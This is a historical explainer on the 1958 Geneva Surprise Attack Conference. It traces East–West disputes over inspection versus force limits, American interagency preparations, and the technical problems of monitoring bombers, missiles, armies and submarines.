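# The 1958 Geneva Surprise Attack Conference: why East and West could not agree on inspection

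## What was the conference, and why was surprise attack on the agenda in 1958?

At the Geneva Surprise Attack Conference, military, diplomatic and scientific experts from ten states met from 10 November to 18 December 1958 to study ways of preventing surprise attacks. Five states belonged to NATO (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Italy) and five to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania). William C. Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defense, led the American delegation, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one.

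The conference's full official title, which appears in the USSR's *Letter dated 16 January 1959 from the Permanent Representative* (1959), described a meeting of experts to study "possible measures which might be helpful in preventing surprise attack" and to write a report on them for the governments. The experts never agreed on a report. They recessed on 18 December 1958, and in a note of 10 January the USSR (1959) proposed resuming on 15 January. The delegations did not meet again, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III* dates the suspension to 21 January 1959.

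The two sides disagreed about what they had come to discuss. The Western experts wanted a technical study of how inspectors could watch bombers, missiles and other forces. The Soviet side proposed ground posts and aerial inspection in limited zones, and tied both to troop cuts and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. According to a Moscow radio broadcast that the CIA (1958) transcribed, Kuznetsov said on the opening day that reliable steps against surprise attack depended on a complete ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons. Neither position was new in November 1958, and the governments had been offering and rejecting each other's inspection schemes for more than three years.

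### Why a first strike was frightening

A surprise attack begins before the victim has enough warning to protect its forces or respond. Armies have always sought surprise, and the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), a panel of American officials, officers and scientists under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, observed that it plays a part in everything from border raids to thermonuclear strikes. The group considered the problem to be chiefly one of thermonuclear strikes. Thermonuclear weapons now existed in large numbers, and jet aircraft and ballistic missiles could carry them over long distances. One hydrogen bomb could wreck an airfield and every aircraft on it, so a state that struck first might hope to destroy most of its enemy's means of retaliation within a few hours.

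Warning time, the interval between the first reliable sign of an attack and its arrival, was shrinking as well. A jet bomber took many hours to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, while an intercontinental missile would take about half an hour. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957, and on 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Panel, a committee of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the two countries would eventually be able to annihilate each other. According to the U.S. State Department, the panel also called for urgent study of the danger that a government might misjudge whether it was under attack.

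That danger matters because fear of being attacked can tempt a state to attack first. A state's retaliatory force is the weapons it would use to hit back after an attack. If those weapons sit in the open on a limited number of airfields, a surprise attack might destroy most of them, so a government that suspects one is coming has a reason to use them first.

A government that fears attack may be tempted to strike first. Suppose it puts the chance that its rival is about to attack at $p$. Let $F$ be the damage it would suffer if it struck first and the rival could answer only with its surviving weapons, and let $S$ be the damage if the rival struck first. If there will be peace unless the rival attacks, the expected damage from waiting is $pS$, while striking now brings $F$ for certain. Striking looks better whenever $p$ is greater than $F/S$. If $F$ is a third of $S$, a suspicion a little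 above one in three is enough. If $F$ nearly equals $S$, because most of the rival's weapons would survive, striking looks better only when the government is nearly certain of an attack. No cabinet reasons this baldly, but the ratio shows why vulnerable bombers were dangerous to both sides. Each government also knows that the other can make the same calculation, so suspicion on one side is grounds for suspicion on the other. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1958, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

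There are two broad ways to weaken the temptation. One is to lower $p$ when it is mistakenly high, by letting each side see that the other is not preparing an attack. The working group thought inspection might help here. It gave the example of a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, such as one from a missile launched by mistake, after which a government that knew more about its rival's forces would be less likely to respond with a massive counterattack. The other way is to raise $F$ towards $S$, by protecting retaliatory forces or by agreeing to limit the weapons that threaten them. A force limitation is an agreed restriction on the number, type, location or readiness of weapons or troops, whereas inspection only lets others look at the forces and leaves them unchanged.

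The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack noted that American negotiators had generally treated measures against surprise attack as forms of inspection. Soviet proposals had put more weight on limiting arms. Much of the diplomacy between 1955 and 1958 was an attempt to get around this difference or to exploit it.

### Control posts and Open Skies, 1955

The Soviet government made the first of the two main offers on 10 May 1955, in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated behind closed doors. The offer was a broad disarmament plan that included control posts, which would be fixed stations at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields where foreign officers would watch for military movements.

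The idea rested on the Soviet government's admission, in the same plan, that a state could hide nuclear weapons from any inspector (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*). This admission ended the old Soviet demand for a simple ban without inspection. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said the next day, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control." Armies are harder to hide than bombs, because a state that means to invade has to bring up divisions, fuel and ammunition, and most of it has to pass through a port, a junction or a main road. Officers posted there had a fair chance of noticing an army's preparations, but much less chance of noticing a bomber force preparing to leave its own runways, unless there were also posts on the right airfields.

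In July 1955 the American, Soviet, British and French heads of government met in Geneva, their first meeting in ten years. On 21 July Eisenhower proposed the plan later known as Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Bulganin repeated the control-post proposal the same day. The Western leaders answered that static posts were not enough to guard against surprise attack. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested a trial zone of arms limitation and inspection in Central Europe, and Edgar Faure, the French premier, wanted controls on military budgets. Clemens and Griffiths judge that no real negotiation on disarmament took place at the summit.

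Open Skies suited the threat that most worried the Americans, since photographs could show where the bomber bases were and, if aircraft flew often enough, what was happening on them. Its terms were the same for both sides, but the United States stood to learn much more, because the Soviet Union kept its military geography secret while much of the American equivalent was public. American officials knew this. Three years later the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack found "strong indications" that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced arrangement for access to each other's territory. Soviet leaders who regarded aerial inspection as espionage were hostile, but they understood that the exchange favored the United States.

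Eisenhower offered to combine the two plans in an October 1955 letter to Bulganin, accepting Soviet-style ground teams alongside aerial photography. The Soviet government declined. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, said in November that aerial photography might come at the final stage of disarmament. In December the UN General Assembly urged the subcommittee to give priority to confidence-building measures, which make a state's intentions clearer without necessarily reducing its arms. It named both Eisenhower's plan and Bulganin's as examples. The vote was 56 to 7, with the Warsaw Pact countries against.

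Bulganin later set out the Soviet plan's condition in a September 1956 letter to Eisenhower, quoted in NATO's *The Soviet Declaration on Disarmament of 17th November* (1956). He wrote that ground inspection had value only as "an integral part of the reduction" of armaments and armed forces. By then the United States was willing to merge the two inspection schemes, but not to accept the force reductions the Soviet Union wanted in return.

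### From whole countries to zones, 1956–1957

An inspection zone is a bounded area in which each side may observe the other's forces from the air, from the ground or both. Zones appealed to negotiators because a government that would not open its whole territory might still open part of it, and the two sides could then bargain over how far the zone would extend.

The Soviet government took up Eden's idea on 27 March 1956, proposing a zone covering both parts of Germany and neighbouring states, with ceilings on foreign forces, no nuclear weapons, and joint inspection of troops and armaments. Then on 17 November 1956, in the middle of the Suez crisis and two weeks after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising, Bulganin sent the Western leaders a long declaration on disarmament. Most of it was familiar or polemical, but in one new paragraph he said the Soviet government was ready to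 consider aerial photography in Europe to a depth of 800 kilometres east and west of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces.

A month later, NATO officials circulated a paper that described the declaration as largely a diversion from Hungary but included a member government's careful analysis of the offer. According to that analysis, the western side of the strip would contain all of West Germany and the Low Countries, much of France and parts of eastern England. The eastern side would contain East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and most of Poland, but only a small piece of the Soviet Union. Paris, less than 800 kilometres from the old border between the two German states, would have been inside the zone, while Moscow is about twice as far from that border as the zone would have reached. The offer did not define the zone's northern and southern limits or how the flights would operate.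 The analysis acknowledged that the Soviet government had, at least on the surface, come halfway towards a demand that the Americans called vital. It had agreed to let foreign aircraft photograph territory under its control, which for sixteen months it had refused to do except as a distant last stage.

Clemens and Griffiths describe an American counter-proposal in April 1957 that moved the centre of the European zone eastwards and added a second zone in the Far East. On 30 April Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate, accepted both zones in principle but redrew them to take in large areas with American bases and relatively little Soviet land. Soviet diplomats indicated that the boundaries were negotiable. But the Soviet Union had retreated on ground inspection. It would now allow posts only in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, the eastern United States and the western border regions of the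 Soviet Union. Posts at airfields, where observers might have seen bombers being prepared, would have to wait for a second stage, after deep troop cuts and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons.

Even so, these were the most promising months of the period. The chief American negotiator, Harold Stassen, was a former governor of Minnesota and Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, and he pressed harder for an agreement than most of the administration. In an informal memorandum to the Soviet delegation, since published by the U.S. State Department, he granted that one comment in the Soviet paper of 30 April had "a certain validity" and said that the Americans had authority to meet other delegations halfway. The allies were a difficulty. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Stassen (1957) had to assure the State Department on 2 June that no "paper of U.S. proposals"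 had gone to the Soviets and that the British, French and Canadians had been fully consulted on the outlines of the new position. A European zone would cover other countries' territory, and the four Western members of the subcommittee would not agree to one without consulting those countries.

On 2 August Secretary of State John Foster Dulles presented a joint Western plan in London. According to the newspaper report *West's Plan on Arms*, it offered the Soviet government two options. Either Soviet aircraft would inspect all of the United States and Canada while Western aircraft inspected all of the Soviet Union, or both sides would open Alaska's Aleutian Islands and the territory inside the Arctic Circle to inspection. If the Soviet government accepted either option, the West would propose also opening Europe from Ireland to the Urals or, failing that, a smaller European zone. Zorin responded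 coolly and asked why anyone would want to inspect the Arctic, where he said there was not a living soul.

On 29 August 1957, the four Western governments formally submitted the scheme as part of a larger package. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* gives the package's title as "Proposals for Partial Measures of Disarmament". It combined the inspection zones with an immediate suspension of nuclear tests, a cut-off in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and first-stage reductions in forces. According to Hansard (1957), the record of the British parliament, Britain and 23 other governments sponsored a UN resolution that autumn calling for an agreement along these lines. Although the title called the measures partial, the Soviet government had to accept all of them to get any. It wanted the test suspension, but could get it only by also accepting inspection and the production cut-off,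 which it did not want.

Zorin had already received the Western terms informally, and on 27 August he attacked them for ninety minutes, accusing the United States of designing its inspection proposals to prepare for aggressive war. The Soviet government refused to take further part in the subcommittee. Clemens and Griffiths, who draw on the arms control historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, give several reasons: the all-or-nothing terms, the slow process of clearing every European measure with NATO, Stassen's weakened standing at home, and perhaps a wish to influence the coming West German election. They also mention that month's Soviet missile test, to which Bechhoefer gave little weight. Soviet negotiators returned to surprise attack the following year, so it seems unlikely that the missile had simply made them lose interest.

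Stassen tried to save the inspection zones by proposing them separately. At the start of 1958 he asked the National Security Council, Eisenhower's main forum for defence policy, to approve one zone in Europe and another covering eastern Siberia, the Arctic, the north-western United States and western Canada, along with a two-year test suspension checked by monitoring stations. The European zone would run from about 3° to 28° east and from 45° north up to the Arctic. Its western edge was just east of Paris and its eastern edge was near Minsk, well inside the Soviet Union, whereas the Soviet strip of 1956 had covered Paris and stopped around the Soviet frontier. The argument had come close to being one about longitude. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed the test suspension. Stassen resigned in February, and the administration had no new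 position by the end of March.

### The Arctic zone in the Security Council, 1958

A Soviet complaint about American precautions against surprise attack revived the subject. Bombers on the ground were easy targets, so the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American long-range bombers, had developed a procedure for launching them quickly on an alarm and recalling them if the alarm proved false. It was called "Fail Safe", and later "Positive Control". To the Soviet government, the procedure meant aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs flying towards the Soviet Union. On 18 April 1958 it asked the Security Council to put an end to such flights.

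*Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter* set out options for the State Department's leadership on how to respond. A counter-resolution would, among other things, allow the United States to "seize the initiative and turn pressure upon the USSR". One draft kept the northern inspection zone inside the August 1957 package. Another proposed the zone by itself, but Walmsley assumed there was no time for this because it would need a new decision in Washington and consultations with Britain, France, Canada and Denmark.

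On 28 April the United States introduced a resolution for an Arctic inspection zone, separate from the rest of the package. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1958) reported that the plan was for immediate talks among the subcommittee's members together with Denmark and Norway. The Arctic was a sensible place to start. The shortest routes between the United States and the Soviet Union cross it, so a bomber attack was most likely to be detected there, and inspectors would learn few industrial secrets. But Zorin's objection from the previous summer still applied, because the zone would include few of the bases from which an attack would come.

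On 2 May, ten members of the Council voted for the American resolution, but the Soviet Union, the only member opposed, vetoed it, according to the UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958). Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, called this the eighty-third Soviet veto and said the real purpose of the complaint was to keep American bombers on the ground, where they would be "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative, replied that the Americans had put the draft to a vote knowing it would fail, and that its only purpose was propaganda.

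Walmsley's memorandum suggests that Sobolev had a point, because its case for a resolution is largely tactical. But tactics were not the only consideration. The northern zone had been part of the Western offer since August 1957, Stassen had wanted to pursue something similar on its merits, and Soviet acceptance would have committed the United States to talks it could not easily have left. The exchange also showed that each side feared the other. Lodge defended the flights as protection against surprise attack, while Sobolev said they might start a war.

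The Council then rejected the Soviet draft by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The draft demanded an end to the flights and recommended an early summit meeting to discuss, among other subjects, measures "to preclude the danger of surprise attack". Both governments had asked the Council for talks about surprise attack that afternoon, and each had voted against the other's proposal.

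## How did the two sides agree to meet without agreeing on the subject?

The conference grew out of correspondence about a different meeting, where experts would study how to detect secret nuclear tests. Eisenhower was arranging that meeting in May 1958 with Nikita Khrushchev, who had replaced Bulganin as Soviet premier in March. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, Eisenhower (1958) promised to write again shortly about surprise attack and the Arctic inspection zone. But it was Khrushchev who proposed a meeting on surprise attack, in a letter of 2 July, the day after the test-detection experts began work in Geneva.

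*Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), a CIA paper, quoted from this letter two months later. Khrushchev wanted control measures "combined with definite disarmament steps". He offered aerial surveys of the areas that mattered most for preventing a surprise attack, but did not mention airfields. The previous October he had told the American journalist James Reston that control posts at airfields would be useless because the aircraft monitored there would be obsolete.

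The next day, Secretary of State Dulles wrote about the proposal to James Killian, Eisenhower's special assistant for science and technology. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian* describes a conference on "the technical questions concerning surprise attack" and does not mention the disarmament steps that Khrushchev had attached. On 31 July the United States accepted the meeting on the condition that the experts discuss inspection zones for "illustrative purposes only", without settling the boundaries of any real zone. They would work out how aircraft and ground observers might watch an area, and governments would decide later whether to open an area and which one.

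The CIA analysts doubted that this separation would hold. They expected the Soviet delegates to reply that Central Europe was the most suitable illustration. If the experts then agreed on an inspection system for Central Europe, Western governments would find it hard to refuse it once political negotiations began.

The Soviet government sent its next note on 15 September and explained its position to the UN General Assembly three days later. In the memorandum *Question of Disarmament*, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko (1958), argued that the right amount of inspection depended on how far governments trusted each other and which disarmament measures they were carrying out. Control posts and photography of limited zones could accompany the first steps. Inspection of the whole of the United States and the Soviet Union would have to wait until governments had abolished nuclear weapons, made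 large cuts in their armed forces and closed their foreign bases.

On this view, a purely technical study of inspection could achieve little, because nobody could say how much inspection was enough without knowing which weapons would remain. The Americans wanted to find out first what inspectors could reliably see, then decide which agreements that would support. Each order suited the government that favoured it. The CIA analysts thought Soviet leaders were reluctant to lose their advantage in military information, which those leaders did not want to give up while American bombers stayed where they were. The United States knew less about the Soviet Union and did not want to cut its forces before it could check that the Soviets had done the same.

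### The test-detection conference as a model

The Americans had some reason to think their order could work. In another *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), dated 10 June, Eisenhower had stipulated that the test-detection experts would meet without any commitment on how a test suspension would relate to other disarmament measures. The experts met on those terms from 1 July to 21 August and produced an agreed report.

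The conference opened with two days of manoeuvring, according to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville's account for the CIA. The Soviet delegates tried to extract a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegates refused, insisting that the agenda was technical. The Soviet side asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way.

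After that the experts argued mostly about physics. Soviet scientists tended to make detection look easy and Western scientists tended to stress the difficulties, but evidence could settle some of the arguments. When the Soviet delegation presented theoretical figures for how far away instruments could detect an explosion's sound waves, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 observations from real tests. The actual distances were much shorter, and the Soviet delegates accepted the Western conclusions with minor changes. Several weeks later they made a more sensitive concession, agreeing that a country's own planes might occasionally have to collect radioactive debris over its territory with foreign observers on board.

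The experts also bargained over how many stations were needed to monitor explosions down to one kiloton. The Western side first wanted about 650 and the Soviet side 100. When the experts raised the threshold for reliable identification to five kilotons, the Western side lowered its figure to 160–170 and the Soviet side raised its figure to 130. Near the end, the Soviet delegates accepted the Western figure. Scoville thought the concession on aircraft showed that Soviet negotiators would accept a sound technical position if the West held to it.

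United Nations Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld was also encouraged. In *Question of Disarmament*, a memorandum of 30 September 1958, he suggested that a similar approach could bring progress on other subjects, provided that those subjects left room for non-political study. He mentioned the planned conference on surprise attack but did not discuss how much room that subject left for such study.

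A nuclear explosion produces sound, seismic waves, radio signals and debris, and scientists can estimate how often a given detection network will recognise one. The full title of the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958) refers to detecting violations of a possible agreement to suspend nuclear tests. The experts could leave governments to decide whether to make that agreement because everyone knew that a nuclear test would violate it.

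A planned attack has no such definition. The July *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles* describes the problem as "wholly different in kind and in magnitude" from monitoring a test ban. Inspectors might see long-range bombers moving to forward bases or crews fuelling missiles, but these actions would show only that a country had raised its readiness, which it might also do if it feared an attack.

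Killian thought it possible that no system could give dependable advance warning unless governments had also agreed to limit the number or deployment of weapons. If two governments had agreed to keep bombers off certain forward bases, for example, bombers found there would be violating the agreement, which would be much stronger evidence of hostile intent than if they were allowed there. The test-detection experts had such a rule from the start, since any explosion would break it. The surprise-attack experts would have to assume a rule before they could say how well inspectors might enforce it, and choosing one would require them to discuss disarmament.

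The summer talks also had the advantage that the Soviet government wanted them to succeed. The *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, records general agreement among American officials in October that the experts' report had rested on a Soviet political decision. The CIA analysts had already warned against using those talks to predict the next ones. The subject had been narrow, it served a long-standing Soviet aim, and neither side had needed to disclose military information.

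The technical agreement was also less solid than it looked. The experts had expected the network to identify about nine in ten underground explosions of five kilotons. According to the U.S. State Department, data from a later series of American tests showed that it would identify that share only at 20 kilotons and above, and by January 1959 officials were arguing over how to respond.

### American preparations

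On 3 July, Dulles had asked Killian and the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Killian chaired, for a preliminary study. He said that earlier government studies had not worked out specific inspection systems adequately and that none had taken missiles into account. He wanted to know which Soviet military and industrial activities would give advance warning of an attack, how inspectors could watch them, and how much protection the existing zone proposals would provide. He also asked about ways to reduce the risk of accidental war, and hoped for an answer by the end of the month.

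Killian replied a week later, after the scientists had discussed the subject for two days. They did not think they could study it alone and asked to work with the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA. They also expected the Soviet delegates to complain about American bomber flights. Killian advised the government to analyse in advance the effects of limiting the number of bombers in the air or restricting their routes.

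On 14 July Eisenhower asked for a joint study, and the Interagency Working Group under George Kistiakowsky finished its report a month later. The group's seven members included Richard Bissell of the CIA, the physicist Jerrold Zacharias and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, who had built up the Strategic Air Command. In *Letter From Kistiakowsky to McElroy*, Kistiakowsky told Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy that the members had worked as individuals, not as representatives of their agencies, and were not recommending a US position. He added that very little time remained because the talks might open in the first week of October.

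In its report (National Security Archive copy, 1958), the group listed subjects that its technical panel had not had time to study, including the control of nuclear warheads, restrictions on naval forces, and the complications that each side's allies would create. The panel had therefore left out much of what the other side was likely to raise, because the Soviet government had put nuclear weapons at the centre of its proposals and any European zone would cover allied territory.

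American officials later admitted that they had been underprepared. In a policy paper published by the U.S. State Department, they acknowledged that they had thought more about monitoring nuclear tests than about any other aspect of arms limitation. In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian passed on the science advisers' view that both Geneva conferences had shown the need for better preparation.

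### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The working group had concluded that inspection alone could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive surprise attack, and it doubted that the talks could deal with that threat unless they also covered limits on forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection. In a formal position sent to Dulles on 30 August, they argued that the readiness, location, arrangement and level of forces were matters of disarmament, which was not the subject of the meeting.

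W. H. Minshull, a member of Killian's staff, described the dispute in *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958), shortly before Dulles, McElroy and Killian were due to discuss it on 25 September. He noted that Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, had forwarded the Chiefs' position without specifically endorsing it. On 19 September staff from five agencies had reviewed a draft of the delegation's terms of reference and agreed on nearly all of it, but the Defense Department's representatives insisted on striking out three agenda items that the State Department's representatives insisted were needed for a productive discussion.

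Participants in the same meeting also disagreed about what the United States wanted from inspection. The statement of national policy called for an international system to inspect and regulate armaments. It also mentioned, almost in passing, that inspection inside the Soviet Union would provide valuable intelligence. Minshull thought the Chiefs would have liked to base the talks on intelligence alone. General Byers of the Defense Department tried to remove the whole policy statement from the draft, but everyone else at the meeting voted against him. Soviet commentators soon accused the Americans of coming to Geneva to collect military information. This was an exaggeration, since the State Department and the science advisers plainly wanted more, but Minshull's memorandum suggests it was fairly accurate about one faction.

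The Chiefs had not formally defended their position, but Minshull had repeatedly heard officers make the same arguments in private. They said the United States relied on great strength in a few types of weapon to deter a more varied Soviet threat, so an agreement that limited only bombers and long-range missiles would weaken it more than it weakened the Soviet Union. They also argued that if the delegation discussed such limits, propaganda and public opinion might push the government into accepting them. Congress might then feel safe and cut the military budget.

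When someone said the experts would only hold a technical discussion, the officers replied that they had heard this before. American policy had been to accept a test suspension only as part of a comprehensive programme with monitoring and controls on nuclear material. But on 22 August, the day after the test-detection experts successfully finished their work, Eisenhower announced that the United States was willing to negotiate a suspension. The officers believed public pressure had forced the country to stop testing before any inspection system existed.

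The officers had a case. Within four weeks of the experts' findings, Gromyko's September memorandum cited them as proof that governments could police a test ban, and concluded that there was no longer any excuse for refusing one. But under the officers' remedy, the delegation could discuss only how to observe Soviet forces, so it could offer the Soviet Union little except a reciprocal look at American ones.

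Killian told Eisenhower that the study group was having "a very hard time" and that the president might have to decide the question of limits himself, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. In the meantime, a committee of Dulles, McElroy and Killian was responsible for the question. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Mr. Gordon Gray* (1958) records that in early October Dulles doubted the United States would be ready for the expected opening around 1 November. The American position was not yet firm, the United States had not reached agreement with the British and French, and Dulles was still unsure which other countries might join the Western delegation. He thought the government could probably find a way to postpone the talks without looking bad.

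Officials argued over the terms again later that month, in the meeting that also reviewed the test talks. Quarles feared any discussion of limits would let the Soviet delegates bring out all their old proposals, such as "ban the bomb". He believed the United States had won a propaganda victory in the summer by refusing to let the talks become political. Killian answered that, for missiles, every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more observation. Quarles did not accept this. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, did not want to discuss specific numbers either, but he warned that too many restrictions would keep the delegation from exploring Soviet thinking and put the United States at a disadvantage in public.

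William Foster, who was to lead the delegation, suggested discussing reductions in general terms, as percentages or as "minimum" and "substantial" cuts. He had never liked the word "limitation" and wondered whether they could find another. Quarles offered a compromise. The delegates could study the effects of limits while they prepared, but if they felt they had to discuss limits in Geneva, they would first have to ask the three-man committee for instructions. The others seemed to accept this, and the State Department agreed to redraft the disputed part of the agenda. Herter said he would be surprised if the talks ever got that far.

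### The last notes and the delegations

By November the two governments were arranging who would attend. The Soviet Foreign Ministry sent a note on 1 November, and on 7 November the American embassy in Moscow answered with the makeup of the Western side, which now included Italy as well as the four countries from the summer talks. In its reply on 10 November, the day the conference opened, the ministry invoked equal representation for the two alliances and named delegates from five Warsaw Pact countries, according to TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958).

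The ministry also restated the Soviet purpose, which was for the experts to produce practical recommendations for preventing a sudden attack, combined with "certain steps in the sphere of disarmament". It maintained that considering the problem without those steps was useless, and pointed out that the Soviet government had taken this position in Khrushchev's letter of 2 July and in the notes of 15 September and 1 November. The Americans almost certainly knew this, but they came with instructions that assumed a different kind of conference.

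Both governments had reasons to go ahead. A meeting of experts committed neither to anything, and refusing to discuss surprise attack would have looked bad. Herter believed the two countries shared an interest in reducing the danger. The CIA analysts thought the Soviet government hoped to keep disarmament in public view and build pressure for a summit meeting. They also thought it would use the talks to learn what inspection system the Americans had in mind and how much it would demand of the Soviet Union. If the two sides had tried to settle the terms of reference first, there might have been no conference, and each could hope to steer the discussion its own way once it began.

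The delegations reflected what each side expected to discuss. The American delegation included Kistiakowsky and the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner. Albert Wohlstetter served as an adviser, according to the introduction to his *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He directed studies of strategic air power at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force. Together with the military officers, these men could discuss what a radar or a camera would detect and how many aircraft an inspection system would need.

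The Soviet note listed 19 delegates from the five Warsaw Pact countries. Eleven were military officers, eight of them generals. The other eight, led by the diplomat Kuznetsov, had no military rank, and the ministry gave no one a scientific title. The Soviet government's summer team had included Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, but for November it chose people better suited to discussing troop levels, bases and the political terms of a zone.

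The difference came out in the opening speeches. Moscow radio complained that Foster had called the meeting a conference of technical experts and had insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, where Kuznetsov spoke of "preventing" it. An inspection system that adds only a few hours of warning, or catches only some preparations, is still worth having if the aim is to reduce the danger. It falls short if the aim is to prevent attacks, because a country that keeps its bombers and missiles can still use them, and the discussion then turns to getting rid of the weapons. The conference's official title partly suited each side, since it referred both to a study and to "preventing surprise attack".

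The Soviet position was less rigid on what the experts could decide. On the opening day, a commentator on Soviet domestic radio said the experts should pay considerable attention to technical questions, including the means of control and what control could achieve. He described their work as preparatory and said governments would make the decisions. Foster could have accepted all of that, but Kuznetsov wanted the preparatory work to include disarmament, and Foster could not discuss even limits on bombers without first asking Washington.

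## What did the Western experts want to observe, and how would their system have worked?

The Western delegations arrived with a programme of study in which the experts would first list the weapons a state could use in a surprise attack, next survey the instruments that could observe them, and then outline systems combining those instruments. The Soviet side did not accept the programme, but the Western experts still submitted papers under it. The major ones fill about seventy pages of *Documents on Disarmament, 1945–1959*, judging by the page references in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*.

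The CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959) contains a memorandum on how the missile paper came about, which the American missile working group sent to Jerome Wiesner on 15 December 1958, three days before the recess. The five Western states' missile experts did not meet as a group until 25 November. None of the British, French, Canadian or Italian members had worked directly with missiles. The Americans could not be candid with them about American or Soviet programmes, so they cited the trade magazine *Aviation Week* for many technical details.

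William Foster told Dulles on 30 January 1959 that the five states had reached complete unanimity, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. For missiles, this unanimity is weaker support than it sounds, because the allies had little basis for challenging the American figures and the working group credited the tight deadlines with keeping "nationalistic quibbling to a minimum".

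Soviet experts did not check the missile figures with their Western counterparts either. The working group remarked that real working sessions between the two sides would probably have required a good hand computer, graph paper and logarithm tables, which were hard to find in Geneva. In the summer, by contrast, the two sides had argued over data from real tests.

### Long-range aircraft

The United States relied on radar for defence against bombers, and Killian had told Dulles in July that the warning lines would give a few hours' notice of approaching aircraft. Radar detects a bomber only once it comes within range, so it gives no warning while ground crews prepare the aircraft or during the early part of the flight. Killian thought that aerial inspection of Soviet territory, or observers stationed at suitable places inside it, might greatly extend the warning. He expected the difficulties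 to be more military and political than technical, because the value of any scheme would depend on the size of the inspection zone, the number of observers and how freely they could move.

An observer who lives at a bomber base can learn its routine. He can count the aircraft, see how many are under repair, and notice when fuel trucks start working along the whole row instead of part of it. Aerial photographs show less detail, and only at the moment the aircraft passes over, but a single aircraft can photograph many airfields in a day. The photographs can also show that a forward airfield which is usually empty has filled with bombers. An inspection system needs both methods, because observers can watch only the bases they know about and aircraft have to search for the others.

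Western officers had reached much the same view before the conference. In 1957 the Standing Group, the American, British and French committee that directed NATO military planning, wanted the European inspection zone to be as wide as possible. It also wanted air inspection combined with ground inspection by static and mobile units. Unlike a team confined to one airfield, a mobile team can drive to a place that looks odd in an aerial photograph.

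The choice of where to inspect mattered as much as the method. The United States had asked the Security Council for an Arctic inspection zone months before the conference, yet Eisenhower told his science advisers afterward that he questioned the importance of the far north, which he saw as "simply an area of passage".

### Ballistic missiles

Missiles were harder to inspect because inspectors first had to find them. The working group had plenty of information about cameras and other search equipment, but doubted how reliably it could find and verify different types of launching site. The group recommended testing the equipment on real missile sites and other ground installations before any further talks.

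Aerial surveys would have been too slow to keep track of mobile launchers. A reconnaissance aircraft photographing a strip 50 kilometres wide at 800 kilometres an hour would cover 40,000 square kilometres an hour, so surveying the Soviet Union's 22.4 million square kilometres would take 560 flying hours. Twenty aircraft, each photographing for four hours a day, could finish in a week of clear weather, but cloud over the Soviet Union would have made the survey take longer. Analysts would then have to examine the film. A delay of some weeks would be tolerable for a concrete launch site with its own railway line, because the site would still be there, but a launcher that travelled by road or rail could have moved before the aircraft landed.

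The working group did not know whether Soviet missile sites would be fixed or mobile, because American intelligence on Soviet deployment plans was too poor. The group had "considerable difficulty" devising a system that would cover both, and it asked for every effort to get a more definite answer.

Once inspectors had found a fixed missile site, observers stationed there could have watched for fuelling. The first intercontinental missiles used liquid oxygen, which boils away, so crews filled the tanks shortly before a launch. The observers could have seen the missile on its pad and the tank cars beside it, but they would not have known why crews were fuelling it.

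### Ground forces and navies

Inspectors could see more of armies than of other forces. Observers at railway junctions, much like those at the Soviet control posts, could report troop trains, and aircraft could photograph the places where the troops gathered.

Eisenhower believed that this would help even against a nuclear attack. He told his advisers that to profit from a massive surprise attack, the Soviet Union would have to prepare forces to move into the devastated areas, "and these we could see". The argument is stronger for Europe than for the United States, because the Soviet Union would need an army close to the border to occupy West Germany but would not need to move any divisions if it wanted only to destroy American bombers before they could be used.

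Aircraft can find a surface fleet, and observers in a port can count the ships that leave, but Kistiakowsky reported that the experts had seen no way to monitor submarines that launched missiles. Port observers might have known how many submarines were away but not where they were, and a submarine on patrol does much the same thing the day before an attack as on any other day.

### Getting a report out

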